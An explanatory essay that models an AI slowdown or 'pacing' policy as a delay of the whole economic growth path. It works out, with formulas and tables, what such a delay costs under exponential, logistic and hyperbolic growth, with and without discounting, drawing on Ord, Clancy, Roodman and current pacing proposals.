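# Modelling an AI slowdown as a delay of the whole growth path

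## What it means to move a growth path later in time

A slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) is any policy that makes more capable AI systems arrive later than they otherwise would. People who favour one mostly cite safety, because researchers would have longer to learn how to control the systems and governments would have longer to prepare. People who oppose one mostly point to what the world would go without in the meantime, chiefly economic growth and medical progress. Estimating that loss requires an assumption about what happens after the slowdown ends. The simplest assumption is that the economy follows the same path it would have followed without the slowdown, but some years later. The loss is then whatever people miss because of the delay.

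### Proposals to slow AI

In *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly everything) by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. The group offers this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, told Axios, in *First look*, that a delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings.

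Shorter delays are called pacing. Also in July 2026, 1,386 employees of the companies that build the most capable models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up the phrase in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), in which Karpf is otherwise sceptical of letting the industry police itself. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for legislation that includes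 speed limits, such as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a markedly more capable new model to improve later models.

What pacing would amount to in practice is unsettled, as Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains. The definition that lends itself best to arithmetic comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, who take it to mean moderating the time at which developers build AIs above a given level of capability. On that definition every rule has a length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, worked out some of these lengths with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. If the 60-to-90-day waiting period applied from January 2027 to every improvement in the models, it would put off the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation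 of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day period, which Anthropic has promised to try, would put the same two milestones off by about two and four weeks if it stayed in force throughout. Holding up a single large training run for six weeks, while research carries on, would gain only two or three days. (All of these are medians of wide distributions.)

People who object to slowing AI on economic grounds usually don't say how long the delay would be or how much money it would cost. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI czar, attacked efforts to slow the technology for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth" (Fortune, 2026). In a September forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asked how much damage each year of delay would do, and remarked that great analysis of the question was hard to find.

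### The time shift

The flow x(t) is the quantity to be added up over time, such as output per year or welfare per year. In the examples, today's output is 1, so a flow of 3 is three times what the economy produces now. A *time shift* of length D makes every later state of the world arrive D years late and changes nothing else. The flow stays at x(0) for D years and then equals x(t − D). With a shift of ten years, people in 2050 have the output they would otherwise have had in 2040, and people in 2090 have what they would have had in 2080, so the delay stays at ten years.

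The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same device, mostly in the other direction. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he defines an "advancement" as a shift of the whole future curve to the left, so that humanity reaches each level sooner. A delay shifts the curve to the right, which leaves a gap between the present and the start of the delayed curve. Ord fills this gap with a flat line at today's level. The flat line is a simplification, since nobody expects an economy to freeze and then resume growing as if nothing had happened, but for a short delay the exact shape of the join matters little.

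For a long delay it can matter a good deal, and D needs a careful definition. In everything that follows, D is the delay to the flow itself, not to the release date of a model. The ten years in *AI 2040* are a delay to superintelligence, and the economy keeps growing during them. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in an interview with Kokotajlo, describe a slowdown in which the economy still grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, with governments capping growth at one doubling per year. That growth would be unprecedented, so a ten-year delay to one milestone is evidently compatible with a much shorter delay to output.

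Ord also distinguishes a delay, which slides the curve later in time, from a slow-down in the strict sense, which stretches the curve horizontally so that the lateness keeps growing. Lifland's estimates look more like stretching, because the waiting period moves one milestone by two months and a later one by up to five, whereas a pure shift would move both by the same amount. If the government lifted the rule, the lateness might stop growing, and the result from then on would be a shift, provided the world resumed its old path. That is a large assumption, and assessing it requires evidence about how AI programmes restart.

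The *gap* is how far the delayed path is below the original path at the same date. One can state it as a difference, a ratio or a difference in logarithms. The choice matters because the gap from the same delay can be constant on one measure and grow explosively on another. How the gap changes over time also depends on the curve being shifted.

Under exponential growth the economy expands at the same percentage rate g every year:

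x(t) = e^(gt)

At 2% a year, output doubles about every 35 years, for ever.

Logistic growth is S-shaped. It starts out nearly exponential, at an early growth rate k, and levels off at a ceiling K, the highest level the flow can reach as a multiple of today's:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−kt))

Hyperbolic growth speeds up as it goes. The growth rate rises as a power of the level already reached, so that growth rate = s × x^B, where the scale exponent B measures how strongly size feeds back into speed. Solving that equation gives

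x(t) = (1 − t/T)^(−1/B), with T = 1/(sB)

and at the date T the expression is infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. With B = 1, output doubles by the halfway point, doubles again in half of the time that remains, and so on, until infinitely many doublings have fitted into a finite number of years.

### Discounting

Adding up a gap that lasts for decades requires deciding how much weight to give later amounts. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which that weight falls, so an amount t years away counts for e^(−rt) of its face value. At 5% a year, output 14 years from now has about half the weight of output today, and output 50 years from now has about a twelfth.

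Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), an online calculator from a large philanthropic funder, measures the value of faster progress as the cash that, paid out today, would leave people equally well off without it. There are ordinary reasons to discount future money. Giving someone a dollar in thirty years takes far less than a dollar now, because money earns interest in between. People in the future will probably also be richer, so they will get less out of each extra dollar.

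Ord accepts both of these reasons for discounting money but neither for discounting welfare. A flow that already measures how well people's lives go earns no interest and needs no correction for people getting richer. The only reason left is a bare preference for good things to come sooner, and Ord, like most moral philosophers and a few eminent economists, rejects it where other people's lives are concerned. So r depends on the flow chosen. It should be something like a market interest rate for output and much lower, perhaps zero, for welfare. Undiscounted sums over an endless future are usually infinite, which Ord avoids by giving humanity's future an end date.

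In the case of AI, the market's discount rate may also depend on which growth path the world is on. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a private investor's forecast, puts 2029 interest rates at roughly 7% with a pause and 11% without any AI regulation. The two numbers are one person's guess, but the reasoning behind such a difference is standard. Using a single r for both paths is therefore a simplification, and it may be a significant one when the growth at stake is very fast.

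### The cost of a shift

Let V be the discounted value of the original path, from now on without end:

V = ∫ e^(−rt) x(t) dt, for t from 0 to infinity

The delayed path has two pieces. For the first D years the flow stays at x(0). A constant flow of x(0) that lasted for ever would have a discounted value of x(0)/r, and the first D years of it account for the share 1 − e^(−rD). After that the entire original path unfolds from its beginning, only with every amount D years further off, so each one carries an extra factor of e^(−rD). The second piece is therefore worth e^(−rD) × V. Together:

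value of the delayed path = (1 − e^(−rD)) × x(0)/r + e^(−rD) × V

Subtract this from V, collect terms, and the cost of the delay is

cost = (1 − e^(−rD)) × (V − x(0)/r)

The second bracket is how much more the original path is worth than staying at the starting level forever. The first is the fraction of that advantage lost by waiting D years. The shape of growth affects the loss only through V, so two very different futures with the same V lose the same amount from delay. If the economy was never going to grow, the second bracket is zero and delay causes no loss. If things were going to get worse, it is negative and delay is a benefit.

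For a short delay, 1 − e^(−rD) is very nearly rD (with r = 5% and one year, 4.88% against 5%). The cost is then about rD times the excess of the path over standing still, which one can rearrange as

cost ≈ D × (rV − x(0))

rV is a weighted average of the flow over the whole future, with nearer years weighted more heavily. A one-year delay therefore loses about one year's worth of the difference between that average and the present flow. Ord gets a similar result without discounting. If the future has a fixed end date, the loss from a delay of length D is about D times the difference between the final level and today's, because the delay replaces a period at the final level with an equally long period at today's level.

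The formula works only if V is finite. If V is infinite, so is the value of the delayed path, and the difference between them is undefined. For a path under a ceiling, V is finite at any positive discount rate, but for exponential growth it is finite only sometimes. A hyperbolic path has no V, because its equation does not define output after T, so the gap can be measured only at particular dates before T.

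### Steady growth as the benchmark

Exponential growth is the natural starting case because rich countries have grown roughly exponentially. According to AEI's *The Greatness of Growth and the American Dream*, US output per person grew by just under 2% a year from 1950 to 2024.

If a path growing at a constant rate g is delayed by D years, its level after the delay is e^(g(t−D)) instead of e^(gt). The ratio of the delayed level to the original is e^(−gD), which does not depend on t, so the delay is equivalent to a permanent loss of a fixed percentage, 1 − e^(−gD). At 2% growth, the loss is about 2% for a one-year delay and about 18% for a ten-year delay. The gap in dollars keeps growing because it is a constant share of a growing economy.

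The total depends heavily on r. The discounted value of the path is V = 1/(r − g), which is finite only if r exceeds g. Here is a one-year delay at 2% growth, with both V and the cost in years of today's output:

| Discount rate r | V | Cost of a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 33.3 | 0.65 |
| 3% | 100 | 1.97 |
| 2.5% | 200 | 3.95 |
| 2.1% | 1,000 | 19.8 |

At a discount rate of 2%, the total is infinite. The same delay to the same economy therefore costs three months of output or twenty years, depending on a rate about which reasonable people differ by several percentage points. At r = 5%, a ten-year standstill costs about 5.2 years of output. The short-delay rule would give 6.7, so it is not much use for delays that long.

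The loss as a *share* of V hardly depends on r. For a short delay it is about gD, or 2% for one year at 2% growth. By this measure, a one-year standstill would make up for this loss if it reduced the chance of losing the entire future path by about two percentage points.

### A trillion dollars for eighteen days

The best-known recent calculation of this kind concerns a speed-up. Matt Clancy is an economist at Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund, which funds research into faster progress. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026), an essay on the Abundance and Growth Blog, he asks what it would be worth to the United States to grow by 2.1% instead of 2% for one year and then return to 2%. Output per person is about $90,000, so the extra 0.1 percentage points would add $90 per person, or $30.6 billion across 340 million people. The gain recurs every year because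 later growth builds on the slightly higher level. Clancy compares this to a runner who sprints briefly, returns to the old pace and stays ahead.

The average American is about 40 and has some 25 working years left, and $30.6 billion a year for 25 years is $765 billion. Clancy also counts gains in health. US life expectancy has been rising by about 0.1 years per year, so if progress runs 5% faster for one year, people gain an extra 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. At $282,000 for a year of life, the bottom of the range the US health department uses, that is worth $1,410 a person and $479 billion in total. The two gains together come to about $1.2 trillion.

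After the fast year, output is 1.021 times its starting level. Ordinary 2% growth would have taken 1.0495 years to reach that level, so the fast year shifts the whole path earlier by 0.0495 years, or 18 days. One can therefore read the essay as valuing those 18 days at about $1.2 trillion for one country, or some $66 billion a day.

Clancy acknowledges that the rough version leaves out population change and people not yet born, holds the $90 constant when it should grow with the economy, and does not discount. The last two errors have opposite effects, and their combined effect here is reasonable. A gain that grows at rate g, discounted at rate r, is worth 1/(r − g) times its first-year amount, so multiplying by 25 is equivalent to using a discount rate four points above the growth rate. The fuller calculator, which follows both paths for 300 years, also gives $1.2 trillion on its default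 settings. If r − g were one point instead of four, the income part would be four times as large.

*Séb Krier* (2026), a June post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted a comment in which Krier, who writes on AI policy, used the argument against proposals to pause AI. Talk of a pause made Krier think of "the enormous cumulative value that would get lost over time", longer-lasting poverty, and deaths from delayed medical advances. Krier allowed that a pause might deserve consideration in some circumstances, but held that delaying technology should require strong evidence.

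The reversal is arithmetically sound, since the formula works in both directions, but Krier's comment gives no value for D. If a one-year AI pause took a tenth of a percentage point off US growth for that year and did nothing else, it would set the country back 18 days and cost about $1.2 trillion. If it stopped all growth for the year, it would set the country back a full year and cost about $24 trillion, scaling up Clancy's figure. Which case is closer depends on how much of growth comes from AI, and economists disagree widely about that. Wachter, in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over ten years, which is about four months of ordinary progress at 2% growth. The paper's own estimate, based on the scale of current investment in AI, is that productivity will rise by a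 factor of about 2.7, equivalent to fifty years of growth at the same rate.

A future of that second kind does not follow a 2% growth path, so the loss from delay is no longer a fixed percentage. If growth runs up against a ceiling, the gap between the original and delayed paths widens to a maximum, then closes as the delayed path reaches the same level. With exponential growth at 2%, the gap stays at 2% for each year of delay, however far ahead one looks. If growth is hyperbolic, the gap grows without limit as the date T approaches, because the original path goes to infinity at T while the delayed path is still finite and D years short of its own singularity.

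## The case that a delay only postpones: growth toward a ceiling

If growth has a ceiling, an economy that starts late eventually levels off at the same output as one that starts on time. This is the most reassuring way to think about an AI slowdown, because whatever AI can eventually do for people, it can still do a year later. Clancy's runner, who sprints briefly, stays ahead for ever only because the track has no end, whereas with a ceiling a runner who sets off late eventually reaches the same point.

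People who want to slow AI down often talk in these terms. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that the world has to avoid the risks of AI if it wants to benefit from the growth. On that view, a successful slowdown delays the benefits but keeps nearly all of them.

The argument assumes that there is a ceiling and that waiting does not lower it. The first assumption is fairly safe, at least in the very long run. An economy growing at 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply by about 10^86, and there are only about 10^68 atoms in the galaxy. The second is plausible if physics and natural resources set the limit, but less plausible if institutions do. If both assumptions hold, the remaining question is how much is lost by waiting.

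### Trading a late year for an early one

In his chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), Ord answers this with a diagram and almost no algebra. The curve shows how much value humanity produces at each moment, from today until a fixed end date, such as the sun burning out. The area under the curve is the total value of the future.

Ord starts with an advancement of, say, a year, and compares three regions under the curve. Region A is the thin strip under the first year. Region B runs from the end of that year to the end date. Region C is the thin strip just past the end date, under the curve as it would have continued if history had lasted one more year. The original future is worth A + B. The advanced future skips A but gains C, so it is worth B + C. The difference is C − A, because B, which contains all the complicated history, is in both futures and cancels.

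Each strip is nearly a rectangle. A is about as high as the present level, C is about as high as the final level, and both are as wide as the shift is long. So

change in total value ≈ (final level − present level) × length of the shift

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a shorter essay on the same argument, describes advancing progress as skipping a year at today's quality of life and getting an extra year at the final one. A delay instead adds a year at today's quality of life and removes one at the final level. Similarly, someone who starts a career a year late and retires at the usual age loses a year of pay at the top of the scale, even though the year they missed was the first.

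The rectangles approximate the strips well as long as the curve is not too steep at either end. Ord calculates that if value changes by less than 5% a year, each rectangle is accurate to within 5% for shifts of up to a year, and to within 0.1% for shifts of a few days. For a delay, the early strip is exactly a rectangle, because value stays at today's level until the delay ends.

A one-year delay loses the same amount of value whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. Ord adds that a longer future could matter indirectly, if it gives humanity time to reach a higher level of value. All of this assumes a fixed end date. If the end date moved with progress, the answer would be completely different.

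The total loss doesn't depend on the shape of the curve either, which is harder to believe. Suppose an economy stays at today's output for fifteen years, then jumps overnight to 100 times that and stays there. A one-year delay lowers output by 99 times today's level for one year and has no effect after that. If the economy instead climbs to the same ceiling in a straight line, adding an amount equal to today's annual output every year for 99 years, a one-year delay never lowers annual output by more than today's level, but the loss lasts about 99 years. In both cases, the total loss is 99 years' worth of today's output.

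### The logistic curve

A logistic path is somewhere between the jump and the straight line, and under it Ord's approximation becomes exact. Choose a date M, far in the future, and add up output on both paths until then. The original path produces the area under x(t) from 0 to M. The delayed path produces D years at x(0) and then as much of the original curve as fits into the remaining M − D years. Subtracting one from the other leaves

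loss up to date M = ∫ x(t) dt − D × x(0), for t from M − D to M

The integral covers only the last D years before M. As M moves further out, output in those years gets closer and closer to K, and the integral approaches D × K. The total loss is therefore

undiscounted loss = D × (K − x(0))

The early growth rate k does not appear. The accumulated difference between the two paths converges to a finite number, even though each path on its own adds up to infinity without discounting.

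The largest gap does depend on k. Let m be the date at which the original path reaches half the ceiling, which for a starting level of 1 is m = ln(K − 1)/k. The logistic equation then becomes

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

and the delayed path is the same curve with m + D in place of m. Midway between the two halfway dates, at m + D/2, the original path is as far above half the ceiling as the delayed path is below it. This is where the gap is widest:

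largest gap = K / (1 + e^(−kD/2)) − K / (1 + e^(kD/2)) = K × tanh(kD/4)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is almost equal to its argument when the argument is small and never exceeds 1. So for a short delay the largest gap is about K × k × D/4. A logistic economy grows fastest in absolute terms at half the ceiling, when it adds K × k/4 a year, so this gap is roughly what the economy adds in D years at that rate.

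The formula applies when the steep part of the rise comes after the standstill ends, or more precisely when m is greater than D/2. If the standstill lasts longer than 2m, the gap is widest on the day growth resumes.

### A ceiling at 100 times today's output

Suppose the ceiling is K = 100 times today's output, the early growth rate is k = 0.3 per year and the delay is D = 1 year. Output on the original path grows by about 35% in the first year and reaches half the ceiling after ln(99)/0.3 = 15.3 years. The gap between the two paths is widest half a year later, at 15.8 years, when it is K tanh(kD/4) = 100 × tanh(0.075), or about 7.5 times today's output. Output is then 53.7 times today's level on the original path and 46.3 times on the delayed one.

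The delayed economy starts catching up in percentage terms as soon as growth resumes, but the absolute gap keeps widening for almost fifteen more years. On the day growth resumes, the economy is 26% smaller than it would have been without the delay. That shortfall falls to 23% in year 10, 14% when the absolute gap is widest, and less than half of one per cent by year 30.

The undiscounted loss is 1 × (100 − 1) = 99 years of today's output. World output was $120 trillion in 2025, according to an International Monetary Fund figure cited by Gallup, so 99 years of it is about $12 quadrillion.

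A discounted total takes a little more work. The loss is (1 − e^(−rD)) × (V − x(0)/r), the general cost formula, so the only missing piece is V, the discounted value of the original path. For a logistic curve extended back into the indefinite past, the discounted area has a standard formula, valid whenever r is less than k:

(K/k) × (K − 1)^(−r/k) × π/sin(πr/k)

At r = 3% this is 333.3 × 0.6316 × 10.166, or about 2,140. About 4 of that belongs to the years before today, which leaves V ≈ 2,137. Staying at today's level for ever would be worth 1/0.03 = 33.3, so the original path is worth 2,103 more than standing still. One year's delay loses 1 − e^(−0.03) = 2.955% of that advantage:

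0.02955 × 2,103 ≈ 62

A quick check is to treat the whole undiscounted loss of 99 as falling on one date. The gap is a hump centred 15.8 years from now, so the discounted loss should be close to 99 × e^(−0.03 × 15.8) = 61.6.

Discounting makes the timing of the loss matter, so the shape of the curve matters again. The comparison below uses the same one-year delay and the same ceiling with three early growth rates. Gaps and losses are in multiples of today's yearly output.

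| Early growth rate k | Years until the widest gap | Widest gap | Undiscounted loss | Loss at r = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.5 | 2.5 | 99 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 15.8 | 7.5 | 99 | 62 |
| 1.0 | 5.1 | 24.5 | 99 | 85 |

A faster rise makes delay more expensive, but only because the losses come sooner.

The undiscounted total is harder to defend as a measure of the loss than the discounted one, because the flow being added up is output, not welfare. A 3% discount rate is probably too low for an economy that grows by a third in a year, because fast growth tends to raise interest rates. At 5% the loss is 46 years of today's output, and at 10% it is 23 years.

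### Whether a finite loss is a small one

The gap closes, but the delayed economy never recovers the output it lost along the way. In the example, its cumulative loss equals 14 years of today's output by year 10, 50 years by year 16 and 98 years by year 30. After that the total hardly grows, but it never falls, because the delayed economy would have to overtake the original path, and a time shift rules that out.

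Ord also considers an advancement that wears off before the end of the future, and the same reasoning works in reverse for a delay that the world later makes up. If the delayed economy jumped back onto the original path in year 10, the loss would stop at 14 instead of growing to 99. The loss depends on how rich the world is when it catches up, and with a pure shift the world only fully catches up at the ceiling, where a lost year is worth the most.

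The delay also mostly affects different people from those who live at the ceiling. In the example, about four-fifths of the loss falls between years 9 and 23. Someone who dies in year 20 will have been poorer because of the delay, and won't benefit from output being back to normal by year 40.

This matters most in medicine. The forum essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that a decade's delay to AI would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and ageing that faster medical progress might have prevented. That number looks too high. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so a decade's deaths total somewhat over 600 million, and AI would not have prevented all of them from the first day. But even a tenth of the essay's figure would be a terrible loss, and reaching the same plateau later would not reverse it.

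The best reply is to compare the loss with the whole future. If humanity soon reaches a high plateau and stays there for a million years, a one-year delay loses roughly a millionth of the total. Ord argues that, on a million-year lifespan, advancing progress by one year is about as valuable as raising humanity's chance of surviving the near-term risks by one in a million, and he thinks the improvement in survival odds is much more achievable. By that standard, almost any delay that made AI noticeably safer would be worth having.

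Discounting changes the result greatly. At a 3% discount rate, the one-year delay in the example loses 62 out of 2,137, or 2.9% of the value of the future, so it would have to raise the chance of survival by about three percentage points to make up for the loss. A ten-year delay loses about 545, or roughly a quarter.

These numbers fit the trade-offs in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* quite well. The essay would support a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Under Ord's undiscounted sum, both delays would be worthwhile, the second by a factor of about a thousand. The essay objects to such sums mostly for reasons other than impatience. It argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over such long periods, and that AI systems that wiped out humanity might go on to build a lasting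 civilisation of their own. In that case the catastrophe, though dreadful for everyone alive, would not reduce the value of the long-run future to zero. Someone who accepts either point can't dismiss the loss from waiting as negligible just because the plateau would last a million years.

Leaving survival aside, a temporary loss can easily be larger than a permanent one. At the same 3% discount rate, an economy growing steadily at 2% loses about two years of today's output from a one-year delay, although it never closes the gap. The logistic economy has much more growth to miss, so it loses 62 years of today's output even though it eventually catches up. The permanent loss is larger only when the discount rate is within about 0.03 percentage points of the 2% growth rate.

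A ceiling doesn't put any particular limit on the loss from a delay, because without discounting the loss rises almost in proportion to the ceiling, K, and estimates of K vary widely. If the ceiling in the example were 10,000 times today's output instead of 100 times, a one-year delay would lose 9,999 years of today's output without discounting, or about 4,000 years at a discount rate of 3%.

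## The case that the loss has no upper limit: growth toward a singularity

Under a logistic path, the loss from a delay rises almost in proportion to the ceiling, so removing the ceiling could remove the limit on the loss. Under steady exponential growth, the total loss is still finite if the discount rate is above the growth rate. Under hyperbolic growth, the loss can grow without limit by a finite date.

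A one-year delay loses roughly one year's growth, and on a hyperbolic path each year contains more growth than the last. *Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014), a paper on how to recognise unsustainable price rises, gives a simple stepwise example. A population starts at two and grows at 2% a year, and its growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles. The first doubling takes 34.65 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the singularity comes after 69.3 years.

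A second population that follows the same course one year late is only 2% to 4% smaller for the first half-century. But when the first population reaches 1,024, about seven weeks before its singularity, the second has reached only about 124, because the one-year delay now spans three doublings.

### Shifting the hyperbola

In the smooth version, output obeys

dx/dt = s × x^(1+B), with x(0) = 1

To solve this, move the x terms to one side, which gives x^(−1−B) dx = s dt, and integrate from today to date t:

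(1 − x^(−B)) / B = s × t

Rearranged, x^(−B) = 1 − sBt. The quantity x^(−B) therefore starts at 1 and falls in a straight line until it reaches zero at T = 1/(sB), and output is infinite when x^(−B) is zero. In terms of x, this is the hyperbolic path from section 1:

x(t) = (1 − t/T)^(−1/B)

A delay of D years replaces t with t − D once the standstill is over:

delayed x(t) = (1 − (t − D)/T)^(−1/B)

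This is the same curve with its singularity at T + D. Dividing the original path by the delayed one gives

ratio = ((T − t + D) / (T − t))^(1/B)

As t approaches T, the numerator shrinks to D and the denominator shrinks to zero, so the ratio grows without limit. The delayed path is still finite at T, where it equals (T/D)^(1/B).

This example uses T = 20 years, D = 1 year and B = 0.55. The value of B comes from *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), which fits world output since 10,000 BCE with a hyperbolic model that includes random shocks. Output and accumulated loss are in multiples of today's yearly output.

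| Time left before T | Original path | Delayed path | Ratio | Loss accumulated so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.19 | 2.2 |
| 5 years | 12.4 | 8.9 | 1.39 | 9.5 |
| 1 year | 232 | 66 | 3.5 | 122 |
| 0.1 year | 15,265 | 195 | 78 | 1,602 |
| 0.01 year | about 1 million | 228 | 4,408 | about 12,000 |

At T itself the delayed economy is at 232, exactly where the original was a year earlier.

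These parameters imply that output is growing at 9.1% a year today, which is much too fast. In Roodman's data, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of a little under 4% a year. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ratios, because T appears in the formula only through the time left. An economy with fifty years to go would have the same ratios at the same distances from its own singularity.

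The ratio depends only on the time remaining before T divided by the length of the delay. With B = 0.55, the original economy is twice the size of the delayed one when the remaining time is about 2.2 times the delay, which is 26 months for a one-year delay and 52 hours for a one-day delay. A shorter delay therefore produces the same ratios, but closer to T.

The gap goes to infinity whether it is measured as a difference, a ratio or a difference in logarithms, but five weeks before T the difference in logarithms is still only 4.4.

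### An infinite gap with a finite total

The accumulated loss can be finite even if the gap is infinite at T, because an infinitely tall spike can still enclose a finite area if it is thin enough.

As with the logistic path, the loss up to T is the original economy's output in the last D years before T, minus D years of output at today's level. On a hyperbolic path, output rises without limit in those last D years, and the loss is infinite if total output over them is infinite.

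Whether it does depends on B. Divide the last year before T into the first six months, the next three months, the next six weeks and so on, each piece half as long as the one before. Whenever the time left halves, output is 2^(1/B) times as high. With B = 1, output doubles as the pieces halve, so every piece produces the same amount (about 13.9 years of today's output when T = 20), and there are infinitely many pieces. With B = 0.55 it is worse, because each piece produces 1.76 times as much as the one before. With B = 2, each piece produces only 71% as much as the one before, and the sum converges. In general,

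∫ (1 − t/T)^(−1/B) dt, for t from 0 to T, is finite if B is greater than 1 and infinite if B is 1 or less

With B = 2 and T = 20, a one-year delay loses about 7.9 years of today's output by date T, even though the gap at T is infinite. That is a small fraction of the 99 years lost in the logistic example with a ceiling at 100. So a gap that grows without limit does not imply an infinite loss.

Counterintuitively, the total is infinite when the feedback from size to growth is weak and finite when it is strong. The growth rate at any date t is 1/(B × (T − t)), so at the same distance from T, an economy with a smaller B is growing faster. It is also already far larger, because an economy with weak feedback must become enormous before its growth runs away. Five weeks before T, output is about 15,000 times today's level with B = 0.55 and only 14 times with B = 2.

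Roodman's estimate of B is well below 1 for total world output but about 1.7 for output per person, though the fit is worse for output per person. Whether the sum converges can therefore depend on the choice between total and per-person output.

### Why discounting does not rescue the total

A positive discount rate usually keeps an otherwise infinite sum finite because, over unlimited time, it shrinks distant amounts towards zero faster than growth enlarges them. On a hyperbolic path, however, the sum becomes infinite at a finite date, when the discount factor is still positive. If that date is 20 years away, the discount factor is 55% at a rate of 3% a year, 14% at 10%, and about one part in 22,000 at an implausible 50%. Multiplying an infinite total by any of these factors still gives an infinite total.

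More exactly, every amount that arrives before T keeps at least e^(−rT) of its face value. The gap is never negative, so

discounted loss up to T ≥ e^(−rT) × undiscounted loss up to T

A constant r does not affect whether the total is finite. If B is 1 or less, the right-hand side is infinite for every such r. If B is greater than 1, the loss up to T was already finite.

The growth rate of a hyperbolic economy eventually exceeds any fixed discount rate, whereas steady 2% growth always stays below a 3% discount rate. With B = 0.55, the hyperbolic growth rate passes 50% about 3.6 years before T.

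Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for the standard theory of economic growth, once joked about the difference between exceeding any bound eventually and exceeding it "before Christmas". *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to the technical paper, recounts the joke. Exponential growth exceeds any bound only eventually, and a discount rate can offset it.

A discount rate that rises with growth could keep the total finite, and section 1's point about interest rates suggests that market rates would rise in this way. But such a rate would keep the total finite by giving output less weight as people become richer, which is close to adding up welfare instead of output.

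People's impatience does not necessarily prevent the explosion itself, either. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which production generates data, data makes machines more productive, and households save part of their income to pay for more machines. Households in the model discount the future at a positive rate, and extra data has diminishing returns. Output and consumption still grow beyond any bound within a finite time, because data does not wear out and the stock of machines keeps growing.

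### After the singularity

The original path is undefined after T. With B = 1 and T = 20, the formula gives minus 20 times today's output for the year after the singularity, and with B = 0.55 it doesn't give a real number. Sornette and Cauwels plot a hyperbolic curve that drops to zero at T because the equation has no solution there.

The comparison therefore stops at T. Under a ceiling the delayed economy catches up, but here we cannot say whether it ever does. By T + D both economies have supposedly reached infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no defined answer.

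An infinite total is also useless for choosing between policies. Take B = 0.55 and T = 20 again, and add up everything each economy produces by date T:

| Delay | Output accumulated by T, in years of today's output | Loss compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | – |
| One day | about 35,400 | infinite |
| One year | 260 | infinite |
| Ten years | 29 | infinite |

The middle column ranks the delays sensibly, because a one-day delay leaves the world far richer than a ten-year delay. But both losses are infinite, since each is infinity minus a finite number. A policy analyst who compared only the losses would have no reason to prefer the shorter delay.

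Ranking policies on the middle column and ignoring the losses works for comparing delays with each other, provided that everyone agrees to stop counting at T. If the count continues for one more day, the one-day delay has an infinite total too. Another method is to compare the paths date by date. The shorter delay never has lower output before T, so it is better on output alone, and showing this requires no infinite sums. But this comparison does not put a value on the loss, and anyone weighing a delay against an improvement in safety needs that value.

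Using the infinite total in that role gives absurd results. Suppose that going ahead immediately leaves humanity a one-in-a-million chance of surviving to T, while waiting one day makes survival certain. A millionth of infinity is still infinity, so the expected output is infinite from going ahead and only 35,400 years' worth from waiting. Going ahead is better by this measure, but nobody should act on that result.

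The same difficulty appears when people weigh AI's benefits against the risk of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, finds that infinite consumption would bring infinite welfare if utility curvature η is 1 or less, but finite welfare if η is above 1. A forum summary of that paper for non-economists, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, explains that if welfare is infinite, any risk short of guaranteed extinction could be worth taking.

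Farboodi and colleagues face the ranking problem in their own model. Economists ordinarily call a household's plan optimal if no other affordable plan gives more discounted utility. That test can't rank plans that all give infinite discounted utility, so they count every such affordable plan as optimal. This definition is a reasonable way to prove that an explosive path can be consistent with sensible saving. But it also implies that a household that waited ten years and then enjoyed infinite utility would have behaved optimally.

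### Countries that start late

Most statements of the growing-gap result are about countries, not about a policy of slowing AI down. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) comes closest to the shifted hyperbola. It models several countries with the same hyperbolic equation, with B = 1 and different initial sizes. The largest country grows fastest and becomes an arbitrarily large fraction of the world economy.

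A smaller country on the same hyperbola follows the leader's path with a delay. If the leader starts at size 1 and reaches its singularity in 20 years, a country that starts at 0.95 reaches its own in 21.05 years. A 5% disadvantage in size is therefore the same as a delay of about a year, yet the leader eventually becomes a thousand or a million times larger than the other country.

The essay calls its conclusions speculative and considers several objections. Countries trade, so growth may depend on the size of a trading bloc rather than a single country. Countries that are behind can also copy inventions instead of making them, and Forethought finds this a fairly convincing reason why the gap might not explode. Once the leader reaches the limits of technology, the others can catch up.

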